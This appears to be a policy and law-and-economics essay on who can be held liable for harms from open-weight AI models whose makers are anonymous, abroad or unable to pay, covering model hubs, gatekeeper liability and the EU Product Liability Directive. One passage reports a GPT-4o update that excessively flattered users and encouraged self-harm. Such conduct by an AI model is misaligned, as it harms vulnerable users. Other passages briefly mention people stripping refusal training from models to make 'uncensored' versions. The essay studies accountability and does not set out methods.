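# Intermediaries as enforcers for AI models released without a responsible party

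## How a model comes to have no one who answers for it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text, images or video. Whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists degrees of release from closed to open. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people make pictures through its own application. Anthropic lets customers' software send requests to Claude, and OpenAI also lets customers adapt GPT-5 on OpenAI's computers. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and a few projects such as BLOOM publish training code and data as well. The step from GPT-5 to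 Llama 4 matters most for accountability, because other people then have the model file itself.

People who have a model's weights can train it further on material they choose. The result, called a fine-tune, usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original cost, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early example. In 2022 the Swiss researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open model from the group EleutherAI, and trained it on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Kilcher's bot posted more than 30,000 messages there. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a model hub, where users upload and download weights and can often try a model in the browser. Hugging Face had no content policy covering the case. Its staff discussed the model on the site's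 public pages and eventually blocked access.

Hugging Face now holds more than two million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download records. Kilcher at least put his own name to the model, but some uploaders don't.

### Why nobody can call the file back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on systems the company controlled. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. The company later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads from Hugging Face grew to more than 3 million a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded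 would still work.

A hub can delete its own copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats deletion as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers but a weak one for motivated people, who can look for a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models also cannot watch how people use them, notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Users can remove the mechanisms that label output as AI-made. Researchers are working on ways to put identifying marks in the weights and to infer which model was derived from which, but making the marks survive further modification is still an open problem.

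### How the maker drops out of reach

A responsible party here means a person or company that others can identify, that a court or regulator can reach, and that can then pay or act. A model can lack one for several reasons.

The simplest way is anonymous upload, where the public sees only a username. Nobody seems to have a good count of these uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 38.7% of downloads since 2020 to models from users with no affiliation, but that is at best a loose upper bound on the anonymous share, since many unaffiliated people publish under their own names.

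Anonymity can also be a marketing device. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its unnamed provider kept every prompt. Earlier nameless models on the same service turned out to come from established firms. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) traced Hunter Alpha to Xiaomi and Elephant Alpha to Ant Group's Inclusion AI in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). The more important difference between Ox Alpha and an anonymous upload is that users sent it requests and never received the weights, so whoever ran it could still switch it off.

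Another reason is that a model's maker may be abroad. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Hugging Face CEO*, that Chinese models make up 41% of Hugging Face downloads. An American victim might find it very hard to collect damages from Alibaba or DeepSeek. But both companies have names, staff, customers and reputations, and a regulator can write to them, restrict their business or take the matter up with their government. A regulator can do none of this with an anonymous uploader known only by a username.

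Some makers are easy to find but don't have the money to pay what a court orders, and lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study from the firm 10a Labs, describe one of the busiest repackagers on Hugging Face as a student with more than 26,000 models, mostly ordinary ones. A hobbyist in that position probably could not pay for a serious harm, even if willing.

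A model can also come to have no one who answers for it through a leak. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta meant to approve applicants case by case. About a week later a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan. It used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central server held the only copy. Users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta was known to have trained LLaMA, but it had not chosen to release the models to the public, and the person who did was an anonymous 4chan user.

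The last way is probably the most awkward for the law. Major developers usually train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then alter the weights to make "uncensored" versions that no longer refuse. Garcia and colleagues found that the people who alter the weights are mostly a separate group from those who compress the altered models to fit ordinary computers. After one large repackager's account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its files stayed in circulation.

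Suppose such a model helps someone commit fraud. The original laboratory trained it to refuse such requests, the person who removed the refusals is known only by a username, and the repackager only changed the file format. Open-weight models often pass through several such stages in several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to settle who is accountable. The responsible party is sometimes still identifiable after a model is altered. The company Venice.ai, for example, openly commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it.

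### An order with someone to receive it

By contrast, Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. In the log he posted, the answers stop at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived (Willison 2026).

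The government never published the order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain activities. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the terms reported in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing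 the restrictions.

Anthropic objected to the order, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

It worked because a company was there to receive the letter and still controlled access to the weights. Meta in 2023 could receive a letter but no longer controlled access to its weights. The same is true of OpenAI with gpt-oss and of any named foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. A court might make such a company pay, or a regulator might change what it releases next, but neither can recall the file. If the uploader is anonymous, there is also nobody a court can order to pay. The only possible enforcers left are the companies that the file, or the business built on it, passes through on the way to a victim.

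### The route from training to victim

In economics and law, a gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding its service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the fullest account of the possible gatekeepers for one harm, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. It sorts the technologies behind AI-made NCII into 11 categories, from training data to payment.

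Someone might download an open-weight image model, fine-tune it to produce sexual pictures of real women, either at home or on computers rented from a cloud provider, and upload the result to a hub. An operator could then use it to run a "nudifier", a site or app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such services built on open models. A schoolboy might find the site through a search engine or an advertisement, upload a classmate's yearbook photograph, pay by card, and send the picture round the school.

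| Step | Who could refuse service | What that company can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | Cloud provider | The customer's account, payments and use of computing | The purpose of the work; anything done on a home computer |
| Publication | Model hub | The file, its name, description and tags, the number of downloads | What people do with the file afterwards |
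| Running, on a general service | The service that runs the model for visitors | Each request and each output | Use of the same model elsewhere |
| Running, on a dedicated site or app | Web host, content-delivery firm, sign-on provider | The operator's account and the public face of the site | Individual pictures; often the model behind them |
| Discovery | Search engine, app store, advertising platform | Queries, listings, advertisements, app downloads | Which model an app uses |
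| Payment | Card network, payment processor | The merchant, the amounts, any complaints | The material sold; all free use |

The second running row exists because the operator of a nudifier sees everything but is usually the wrongdoer, so it makes more sense to ask the company serving the operator to act. An audit of 85 nudifier sites by the publication Indicator, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them and Google provided simple sign-on to 53. Those numbers suggest a chokepoint, a step that passes through so few gatekeepers that their refusal would matter. In one example of refusal, Mr.DeepFakes, a site for fake pornography with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service. Neither the provider's name nor its reasons became public.

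Gatekeepers also pressure one another. In spring 2025, Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models built to recreate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulation and to pressure from payment processors, which do not handle model files.

But much use doesn't involve most of the intermediaries in the table. A person who fine-tunes a model at home, or downloads one and runs it on a laptop, needs no app store or card payment. At most, the hub hosting the model has one chance to refuse, before the download.

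### High-volume harm and single-copy harm

How much that gap matters depends on the harm. NCII and fraud do their damage through volume. Ding and colleagues report figures from the analysis firm Graphika, which found that 34 nudifier services together drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Supply responds to which tools are easy to get. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of models on Hugging Face and Civitai that imitate real people jumped in August 2024, the month a capable open-weight image model called Flux came out. Making access harder reduces this kind of harm, even if some people persist.

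Other harms require only one person with one copy of the model. The usual examples are a serious cyberattack and help with a biological weapon. It is uncertain how close open-weight models are to providing that help with a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. OpenAI also reported that versions it had fine-tuned for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. A high test score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but the gap between open and closed models has narrowed.

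A rough calculation shows that a hub's refusal to host a file can do much more to reduce fake nudes than to prevent a serious attack. Suppose a hub deletes a file and nine in ten of the people who wanted it give up. If the rest use it no more than before, the volume of fake nudes made with that file might fall by something like nine tenths. Now suppose that twenty people wanted a file for a serious attack, and that each independently had the same one-in-ten chance of finding another copy. The chance that at least one of them finds one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Determined attackers would presumably do better than one in ten, which would raise the figure. An attacker can also get what they need from the hub in an afternoon and never deal with any of the other companies, whereas a seller of fake nudes has to let strangers find the site and pay for it month after month.

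## When making a third party police wrongdoing works

People who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, but that reason is limited by how much they can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might become liable for $100,000. That person will act as if the liability were $30,000, because they would lose everything they own in either case.

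The chance of getting caught matters too. Call the harm h, the wrongdoer's assets w, and the chance that somebody identifies the wrongdoer and wins in court q. The expected penalty is then

q × min(w, h),

where min(w, h) means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a hobbyist with $10,000 publishes a model that does $1 million of harm, and the chance of a successful lawsuit is 1%. The expected penalty is 1% of $10,000, or $100. Economists usually recommend making up for a low chance of detection with a proportionally larger fine, which here would be $100 million. The hobbyist still has only $10,000, so the expected penalty stays at $100.

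Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers treated the "judgment-proof" wrongdoer and the "disappearing defendant" as the same thing, and propose separating the person who cannot pay from the person nobody catches. If a perfect identity check raised q to 100%, the hobbyist's expected penalty would rise to $10,000, still only 1% of the harm. A company with more than $1 million that had been hiding behind a username would face the full $1 million.

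Shavell also found that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while negligence makes them pay only if they took less care than they should have. Suppose a developer could spend $8,000 on safety testing that cuts the chance of a $1 million harm from 2% to 1%. The testing is worthwhile, since it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But suppose the developer has only $500,000 and would certainly be identified. Under strict liability, the testing saves them 1% of $500,000, or $5,000, so they skip it. Under negligence, it frees them from liability and saves them 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, so they pay for it. A hobbyist with $10,000 would save only $100 under strict liability and $200 under negligence, and would skip the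 testing under both.

Shavell considers several remedies, such as requiring people to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money before they start a risky activity, regulating safety directly, and threatening prison. An asset requirement excludes people who could cover the harm they cause on average but not the worst case. If publishing a model required $2 million in the bank, most students and hobbyists would have to stop, including the many who do no damage. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises the same worry about compulsory insurance. Compulsory insurance also tends to make people more careful only when insurers can observe how careful they are.

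Most US states require car owners to buy insurance, and a number plate lets them trace a car to its owner. If a model is released under a username, the natural place to ask for proof of insurance is the hub that hosts it, so an insurance requirement would also need a gatekeeper. The threat of prison can deter someone who has no money, but probably not someone who expects to stay anonymous.

Shavell's remaining suggestion is to extend liability to other parties connected with the wrongdoer. This should reduce risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A large cloud company or payment firm has the assets, but it may have little control over any one model.

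### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people for failing to withhold their cooperation from a wrongdoer. Typical cases at the time were lawyers and accountants whose clients committed fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's conditions for making someone a gatekeeper, which come to this:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
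- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, because a gatekeeper's new duties can sour its dealings with everyone else it serves.

An anonymous hobbyist's harmful model easily satisfies the condition about penalties, as the $100 figure shows. A model from Alibaba or Venice.ai may not, because a regulator can deal with the company behind it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is very hard to justify in corporate law, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than direct liability for those at fault. This is much easier to show where direct liability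 achieves almost nothing.

Gatekeepers' incentives vary. Some companies drop a customer to protect their reputation or because a business partner complains, as Civitai did when payment processors pressed it. But a company can earn money from the traffic that wrongdoers bring. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics does not support a broad shield from liability for platforms, both for this reason and because platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm.

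Reliable prevention is the hardest condition for open-weight models to meet. The music-sharing services of the early 2000s had a similar problem. Napster did not store any songs, but it kept a central list of which users had which files. After a court ordered it to block infringing files, early reports cited in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) suggested that it had stopped more than half of all exchanges. Later file-sharing programs worked without a central list. According to Zittrain, the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, the maker of one such program, had no practical effect on their distribution and use. A hub has control similar to Napster's while people come to it for the file, but as little as Grokster had once they have their own copies.

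How hard it is to detect wrongdoing depends on what the gatekeeper has to recognise. Hamdani notes that a chat-room operator can find most hate speech with a simple text search but cannot tell whether a damaging statement about someone is false. Image models differ in the same way. A fine-tune that carries an actress's name and a "nude" tag is easy to find, and a hub has little need to investigate its purpose. A general image model that can undress anyone may look just like one that illustrators use every day. Hamdani's broader point is that online hosts can nearly always remove something but often can't tell its lawful uses from its unlawful ones.

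### Bouncers, chaperones and whistleblowers

Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper can do. Bouncers refuse to deal with people who fail some simple test. Chaperones have a continuing relationship with a client, which lets them watch and influence what the client does. Zittrain's summary also includes whistleblowers, who tell the authorities when they notice something wrong.

A hub that deletes files that match a list of banned files acts as a bouncer, and so does a card network that turns away blacklisted merchants. A service that runs a model for visitors is better placed to act as a chaperone, because it can see each request and notice if a user keeps rewording one that was refused. Cloud providers fall in between, because they have long relationships with customers but usually don't look at what those customers are computing.

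A company that can only act as a bouncer should not be given a chaperone's duties. Lawyers and accountants can supervise clients because they learn the client's business and already know the rules. Zittrain observes that the operator of an online bulletin board would have to become familiar with everything users post and judge whether it is true. A model hub with two million models is in a similar position. Its staff have never met most of the uploaders, and its contact with a downloader may last only as long as the download.

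Whistleblowing demands less of gatekeepers, who only have to report a suspicion. Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to extend this duty, which banks already have under money-laundering rules, to lawyers, accountants and investment banks. Gatekeepers who reported in good faith would gain immunity from lawsuits. Tuch thinks this would make them more watchful, because they could no longer protect themselves by avoiding knowledge. But it is hard to decide how broad the immunity should be. A firm with narrow immunity may be worse off for reporting, since it has admitted to seeing warning signs, while a firm with broad immunity can file a report and stop checking.

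Anonymous models pose another difficulty, because the report may contain only a username and a network address. Tuch adds to the proposal by suggesting that gatekeepers working on the same transaction share information, since each may know too little alone to become suspicious. This addition may be more useful for anonymous models. With a nudifier, for example, the hub knows the model and the payment company knows the merchant, but neither can easily see that the two are connected.

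### The argument for holding intermediaries liable

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) argued that internet providers should bear some responsibility for the viruses and worms that pass through their networks. Virus writers are hard to trace and could never pay for damage that sometimes runs to billions of dollars.

The argument for holding a third party responsible begins with a case in which doing so is unnecessary. Suppose a retailer employs a delivery driver who is easy to identify and can pay for any accident. It makes little difference which of them the law holds liable, because they can divide the responsibility in the driver's contract. If the best precaution is for the retailer to inspect the van every morning, they will agree on that. But if the driver has no money, both of them gain by leaving the liability with the driver, at the expense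 of any pedestrian the van hits, and only a rule that holds the retailer responsible can fix this.

Most people harmed by AI models, like pedestrians hit by cars, can't bargain with the businesses involved for better precautions. A girl whose classmate uses a site to make a fake nude of her has no contract with the site, the hub that supplied the model or the company that processed the payment.

A wrongdoer being out of reach does not by itself justify making someone else pay. Lichtman and Posner also consider control and what economists call the activity level. An intermediary has control if it is well placed to detect or deter the wrong. They thought internet providers could, for example, notice when a home computer suddenly starts sending identical attachments to thousands of people, and then phone the customer or slow the connection. The activity level matters because even a retailer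 that can't make its drivers any safer should perhaps pay for their accidents, since it will then charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them.

They doubted that the activity-level argument could by itself justify making internet providers liable, since new subscribers bring other people benefits as well as risks. The same doubt applies to model hubs, where one useful model can become part of many other people's products. The case for making hubs liable therefore depends mostly on control.

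Some of their examples show where responsibility should stop. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers' calls more closely, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably be worse than the crank calls. Employers usually aren't liable for their employees' bar fights, because they are no better able to prevent them than anyone else. Landlords, however, can be liable for crime that harms their tenants if they take inadequate precautions against it.

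A cloud provider rents out computers much as a landlord rents out flats. A landlord can fix the lock on the front door and respond to complaints without searching every flat. Similarly, a cloud provider might have a duty to know who its customers are and act on credible warnings, without reading everything they compute. The comparison is imperfect because the landlord's precautions protect its own tenants, while the victims of an AI model usually aren't the cloud provider's customers.

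Lichtman and Posner are also suspicious of companies that deliberately avoid having control. They mention taxi firms that make each cab a separate company, and criticise courts for accepting such arrangements as a defence. An AI service might likewise keep no record of its users' requests and then plead ignorance. Some services will have good privacy reasons for this, so a court would have to ask what the company could have done without keeping everyone's conversations.

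### Why a liable host refuses too much

Hamdani agrees that intermediaries should sometimes be liable but objects to making them pay for all the harm their users do. A host that faces the full cost of misuse but receives only a small part of the benefit of lawful use will remove or refuse things worth having.

Hamdani illustrates this with a website of photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing one does 1,000 of harm. The owner can choose between two automatic filters, each costing 20 per photograph. The gentle filter catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. The harsh filter catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones.

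An owner who hosts the site at home and pays for any harm nets 120 per photograph with the gentle filter and 110 with the harsh one, so the owner picks the gentle filter. A hosting company that charges a flat fee considers only its own costs, because it loses no money when photographs are lost. The gentle filter costs it 70 (20 for the filter and 50 in expected liability) and the harsh one costs it 60, so it picks the harsh filter.

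A smaller penalty does not fully solve the problem. If the host gets a flat fee, any penalty makes removal the safer choice, at least until customers start to leave. Hamdani thinks smaller penalties could work for hosts that share in their users' revenue, as auction sites do. If the host in the example receives a tenth of the photographs' value, a penalty below 200 makes the gentle filter better for it than the harsh one. But with those numbers, the host would do even better by not filtering, since it pays the whole cost of the filter and gets only a tenth of the benefit.

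The same reasoning applies to a company that hosts an AI model. Suppose it earns a margin of $1 from each user, and the average user gains $50 beyond what they pay. Each user has a 0.1% chance of doing $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per user. A strictly liable host would earn $1 per user and expect to pay $10, so it would refuse to serve them, even though serving each one would leave society better off by an expected $41 ($50 + $1 − $10).

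Now suppose the host can run a check that costs $0.50 per user and prevents 90% of the harm. For simplicity, assume the check turns away hardly any lawful users. The expected harm falls to $1, and the gain to society rises to $49.50. But a strictly liable host still loses $0.50 per user, because its $1 margin has to cover $0.50 for the check and $1 in expected liability.

A host that charges for its service can add $0.50 to the price, and a user who gains $50 from it will hardly notice. This is close to Lichtman and Posner's reply to Hamdani. They say that sellers in competitive markets generally keep little of the value they create, and that this doesn't excuse them from taking care. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody suggests relaxing the health code for them. If liability drives away users whose presence benefits others, Lichtman and Posner would rather subsidise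 those users than exempt the provider from liability.

That reply is much weaker for a free host. Its $1 might come from advertising or from visitors who later buy something else, so it has no price to raise. To collect even $0.50, it would have to start taking payments, which inconvenience users and cost money to process. The $50 benefit is also only an average. Many people download a model just to try it, and much of the value goes to people who never visit the hub but use an application built on the model.

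A fee would also change who uses the service. Hamdani notes that a lenient provider may attract people with unlawful plans, which pushes up its costs and prices until lawful customers leave for a stricter, cheaper one. Suppose the $0.50 fee drives away half of a hub's lawful users and none of the dangerous ones. The expected harm after the check is then about $2 per remaining user. The host takes in $1.50 and pays $2.50, so it is further from breaking even than before the fee. A government could in principle subsidize the host, but it would have to be willing to pay for downloads of other people's models.

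Lichtman and Posner also argued that viruses drive people off the internet, so weaker liability wouldn't necessarily keep more users online. Most victims of fake nudes aren't the hub's users, and the harm they suffer may not drive any visitors away. The hub therefore has less commercial reason to prevent that harm than an internet provider has to stop viruses.

Universities, which give students free internet access, show how quickly a provider can block a service when its users don't pay. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using Napster on its network, and Yale immediately blocked Napster. A survey that September found that about a third of fifty universities had done the same. Much of what students did on Napster was unlawful, so this doesn't prove that the universities blocked too much. Other universities refused the music industry's requests once the press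 took an interest, which suggests that bad publicity can discourage overblocking, where a cautious gatekeeper refuses lawful material.

### Four rules compared

The table uses the figures for the AI host to compare strict liability with three alternatives. Under negligence, the host pays only if it fails to run the $0.50 check. Under liability after notice, it pays only for harm that happens after someone has told it about the problem. Under a bare identity rule, it must verify its users' identities but owes nothing for what they do. The table assumes that verifying an identity also costs $0.50. The total gain is the gains to users and the host minus the expected harm.

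| Rule | What the host does | Host's profit per user | Expected harm | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Serves without a check | $1.00 | $10 | $41.00 |
| Strict liability, free host | Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability, host that can charge $0.50 more | Checks and serves | $0 | $1 | $49.50 |
| Negligence | Checks and serves | $0.50 | $1 | $49.50 |
| Liability after notice, before any complaint | Serves without a check | $1.00 | $10 | $41.00 |
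| Identity check only | Verifies and serves | $0.50 | $10, less any deterrence | $40.50, plus any harm deterred |

Negligence works well here because the host no longer has to pay for the harm that the check misses, but victims of that harm get nothing from the host. Negligence can still fail for free services. If the check cost $5, it would still be worth running because it prevents $9 of harm, but a host with a $1 margin and no way to charge more would refuse the user instead.

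Someone also has to decide what counts as a sufficient check. Under negligence a court decides afterwards, while under what Hamdani calls monitoring regulation, lawmakers or a regulator specify the check in advance. Hosts that can't predict what a court will demand tend to overdo their checks, so a written standard is safer for lawful users at first. But the standard can go out of date before a court applies it, especially for AI, where detection tools change quickly.

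Liability after notice spares the host from having to search for wrongdoing, but Hamdani warns that it also gives the host a reason not to look. In 1999 eBay deliberately did not screen auctions before they appeared, because what it learned could have made it liable under US copyright law. Zittrain describes two earlier cases that created a similar problem. In 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe for a defamatory newsletter because it believed CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a family-oriented service that removed offensive posts, as a publisher responsible for the posts that remained. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

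Once a complaint arrives, the host instead has an incentive to take the model down, even if the complaint is probably wrong. It earns $1 from each further user and expects to pay $10 if the complaint is right, so at a one-in-five chance of success its expected liability is $2, more than it earns. Removing a general image model costs every lawful user $50, though nothing of value is lost if the model exists to make sexual images of one particular woman. Complaints also tend to come after someone has been hurt. Removal still helps against a nudifier that would otherwise run for months, but it comes too late if the first misuse is a catastrophe.

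The US Supreme Court limited one form of this liability in March 2026, when it ruled unanimously that the internet provider Cox was not liable for copyright infringement merely because it had failed to cut off infringing accounts, as Reason's *Unanimous Supreme Court Says Internet Service Provider Not Liable* (2026) reported. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Decorative Safe Harbors* suggests that the decision may have made important safe harbours largely irrelevant. Safe harbours protect a host from liability, often on the condition that it responds to complaints, and a host that isn't liable anyway has little reason to meet that condition.

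A know-your-customer check, in which a company verifies who its customers are, requires much less judgement from the host. Hamdani compares this kind of duty to a shop's duty to ask for identification when it sells alcohol. The shop can face a penalty for not asking even if the buyer turns out to be an adult. An inspector can easily test whether a shop or a host complies, and the host has no reason to turn away a user who has the right documents.

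Identity checks raise q, the chance of catching the wrongdoer, without giving the wrongdoer any more money. In the AI host example, where the harm is $10,000, a user with $10,000 could pay for all of it once identified, but the hobbyist who did $1 million of harm could pay for only 1%. Prosecutors could also use the name, and some people will behave better because they have given it. But others have honest reasons to stay anonymous, and a dangerous user may show a stolen passport.

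Some scholars of finance have proposed making auditors and similar gatekeepers strictly liable for their clients' fraud. That idea transfers badly to AI models. An underwriter works for a paying client on one share offering at a time, can read the accounts before the sale, and can include the risk in its fee. A hub receives files from strangers for free, and the harm may depend on what someone does with a file years later. Accreditation, which is also used in finance, may transfer better. If hubs relied on outside firms to test models, a regulator could require those firms to meet qualification standards, be independent of the developers who pay them, and publish their methods.

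In several industries, regulators already make large companies police other businesses. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes firms that must write inspection rights into their contracts and punish suppliers that break the rules. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system gives the enforcing company a great deal of unaccountable power. If a cloud provider closes an AI developer's account by mistake, the developer may have no court or official to appeal to.

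Hamdani would combine two of these rules. A regulator would specify how much checking a host must do, and the host would also be liable if it knew of something unlawful and left it up. The host couldn't escape liability by refusing to look, and it would gain nothing from searching far beyond the standard. The regulator might require a model hub to scan each new upload for the names and faces of real people in sexual material, and to remove a model promptly when a complaint about it proves right. A standard for general-purpose models would be much harder to write, because the regulator would first have to say what the hub should look for.

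## Who answers in law when the maker cannot be found

Missing makers were a problem long before AI. If a new heater catches fire, its manufacturer may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to identify. Product law often lets the shopper claim instead from another company that handled the heater on its way to the shop. This substitute defendant has to pay even if it wasn't careless, because the maker is out of reach.

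The most detailed rules of this kind are about to take effect in Europe. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. National parliaments have to turn it into domestic law. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about September 2026, while twelve other countries had drafts.

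Liability under the directive is strict, but victims must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

### How responsibility moves down the supply chain

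If a heater from a factory in Shenzhen sets fire to a kitchen in Lyon, the manufacturer is liable wherever it is based, and so is the maker of any defective part that caused the fire. Because the factory is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer, the company that first put the heater on the European market, or from the manufacturer's authorised representative, someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for it. If there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the victim can claim from the fulfilment service provider, a business that does at least two of the following for goods it doesn't own: storing, packing, addressing and dispatching them.

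The shop that sold the heater is a distributor, so it can avoid liability more easily. If the victim can't identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the shop to name one or to name the distributor that supplied the shop. The shop becomes liable only if it doesn't answer within a month.

An online marketplace gets the same month to answer, but it can be held liable only if its presentation of the sale would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the heater. If the victim still gets nothing, for example because everyone liable is insolvent, a member state may pay compensation through a special scheme, but it doesn't have to create one.

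The rule for shops is the best suited to anonymous makers. A shop only has to record where it bought its heaters, not take them apart, but it bears the risk if it buys from suppliers it can't identify. A similar rule would give model hubs a reason to learn who their uploaders are. It would work much like an identity check, except that each hub could decide how thorough to be.

It is much less clear that the directive already applies to hubs. The table matches each possible defendant with its nearest equivalent for an open-weight model.

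| Possible defendant | Nearest equivalent for an open-weight model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The original developer, or someone who substantially altered the model | A hobbyist usually isn't supplying the model commercially |
| Importer | A company that first supplies a foreign model in the EU as part of its business | Users can download the file straight from abroad |
| Authorised representative | The representative a foreign developer appoints under the EU's AI Act | Many open-weight developers don't have to appoint one |
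| Fulfilment service provider | A company that stores and delivers files | The definition suits parcels better than downloads |
| Distributor | A model hub | A court may see the hub as a mere host |
| Online marketplace | A platform that sells models or AI apps as if they were its own | A free download from a hobbyist involves no trader |

### Testing the directive on a free download

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist uploads an uncensored fine-tune to a hub for free download. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A licence that forbids commercial use might take the model out of this exemption, since open-source licences normally allow any use. But this would hardly help a victim, because manufacturers escape liability if they prove that they never placed the product on the market, and only commercial supply counts as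 placing it there.

A product can be supplied commercially even if it is free. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, give the example of a free product supplied in a sponsoring campaign. Software supplied in exchange for personal data also counts in most cases. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service might therefore be liable, and so might a hobbyist who charges subscribers for early access. The exclusion mainly protects people who give models away outside any business, including many of the uploaders a victim would find hardest to trace.

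The hub's own legal position is less certain. Hugging Face is a business, so a victim could argue that it supplies even a hobbyist's model in the course of its own commercial activity. Under the recitals, providing free software on an open repository is not market supply "unless that occurs in the course of a commercial activity", but they don't specify whose commercial activity counts. They leave platforms that only act as intermediaries in sales between traders and consumers under the separate protection of the Digital Services Act. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to a hub that only stores a hobbyist's file.

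A model's weights are probably software, or at least a component of it, because a computer runs a model to produce results, and the recitals mention software's capacity to cause damage when it runs. The recitals also exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code, and a hub's lawyers might compare a file of numbers to an e-book.

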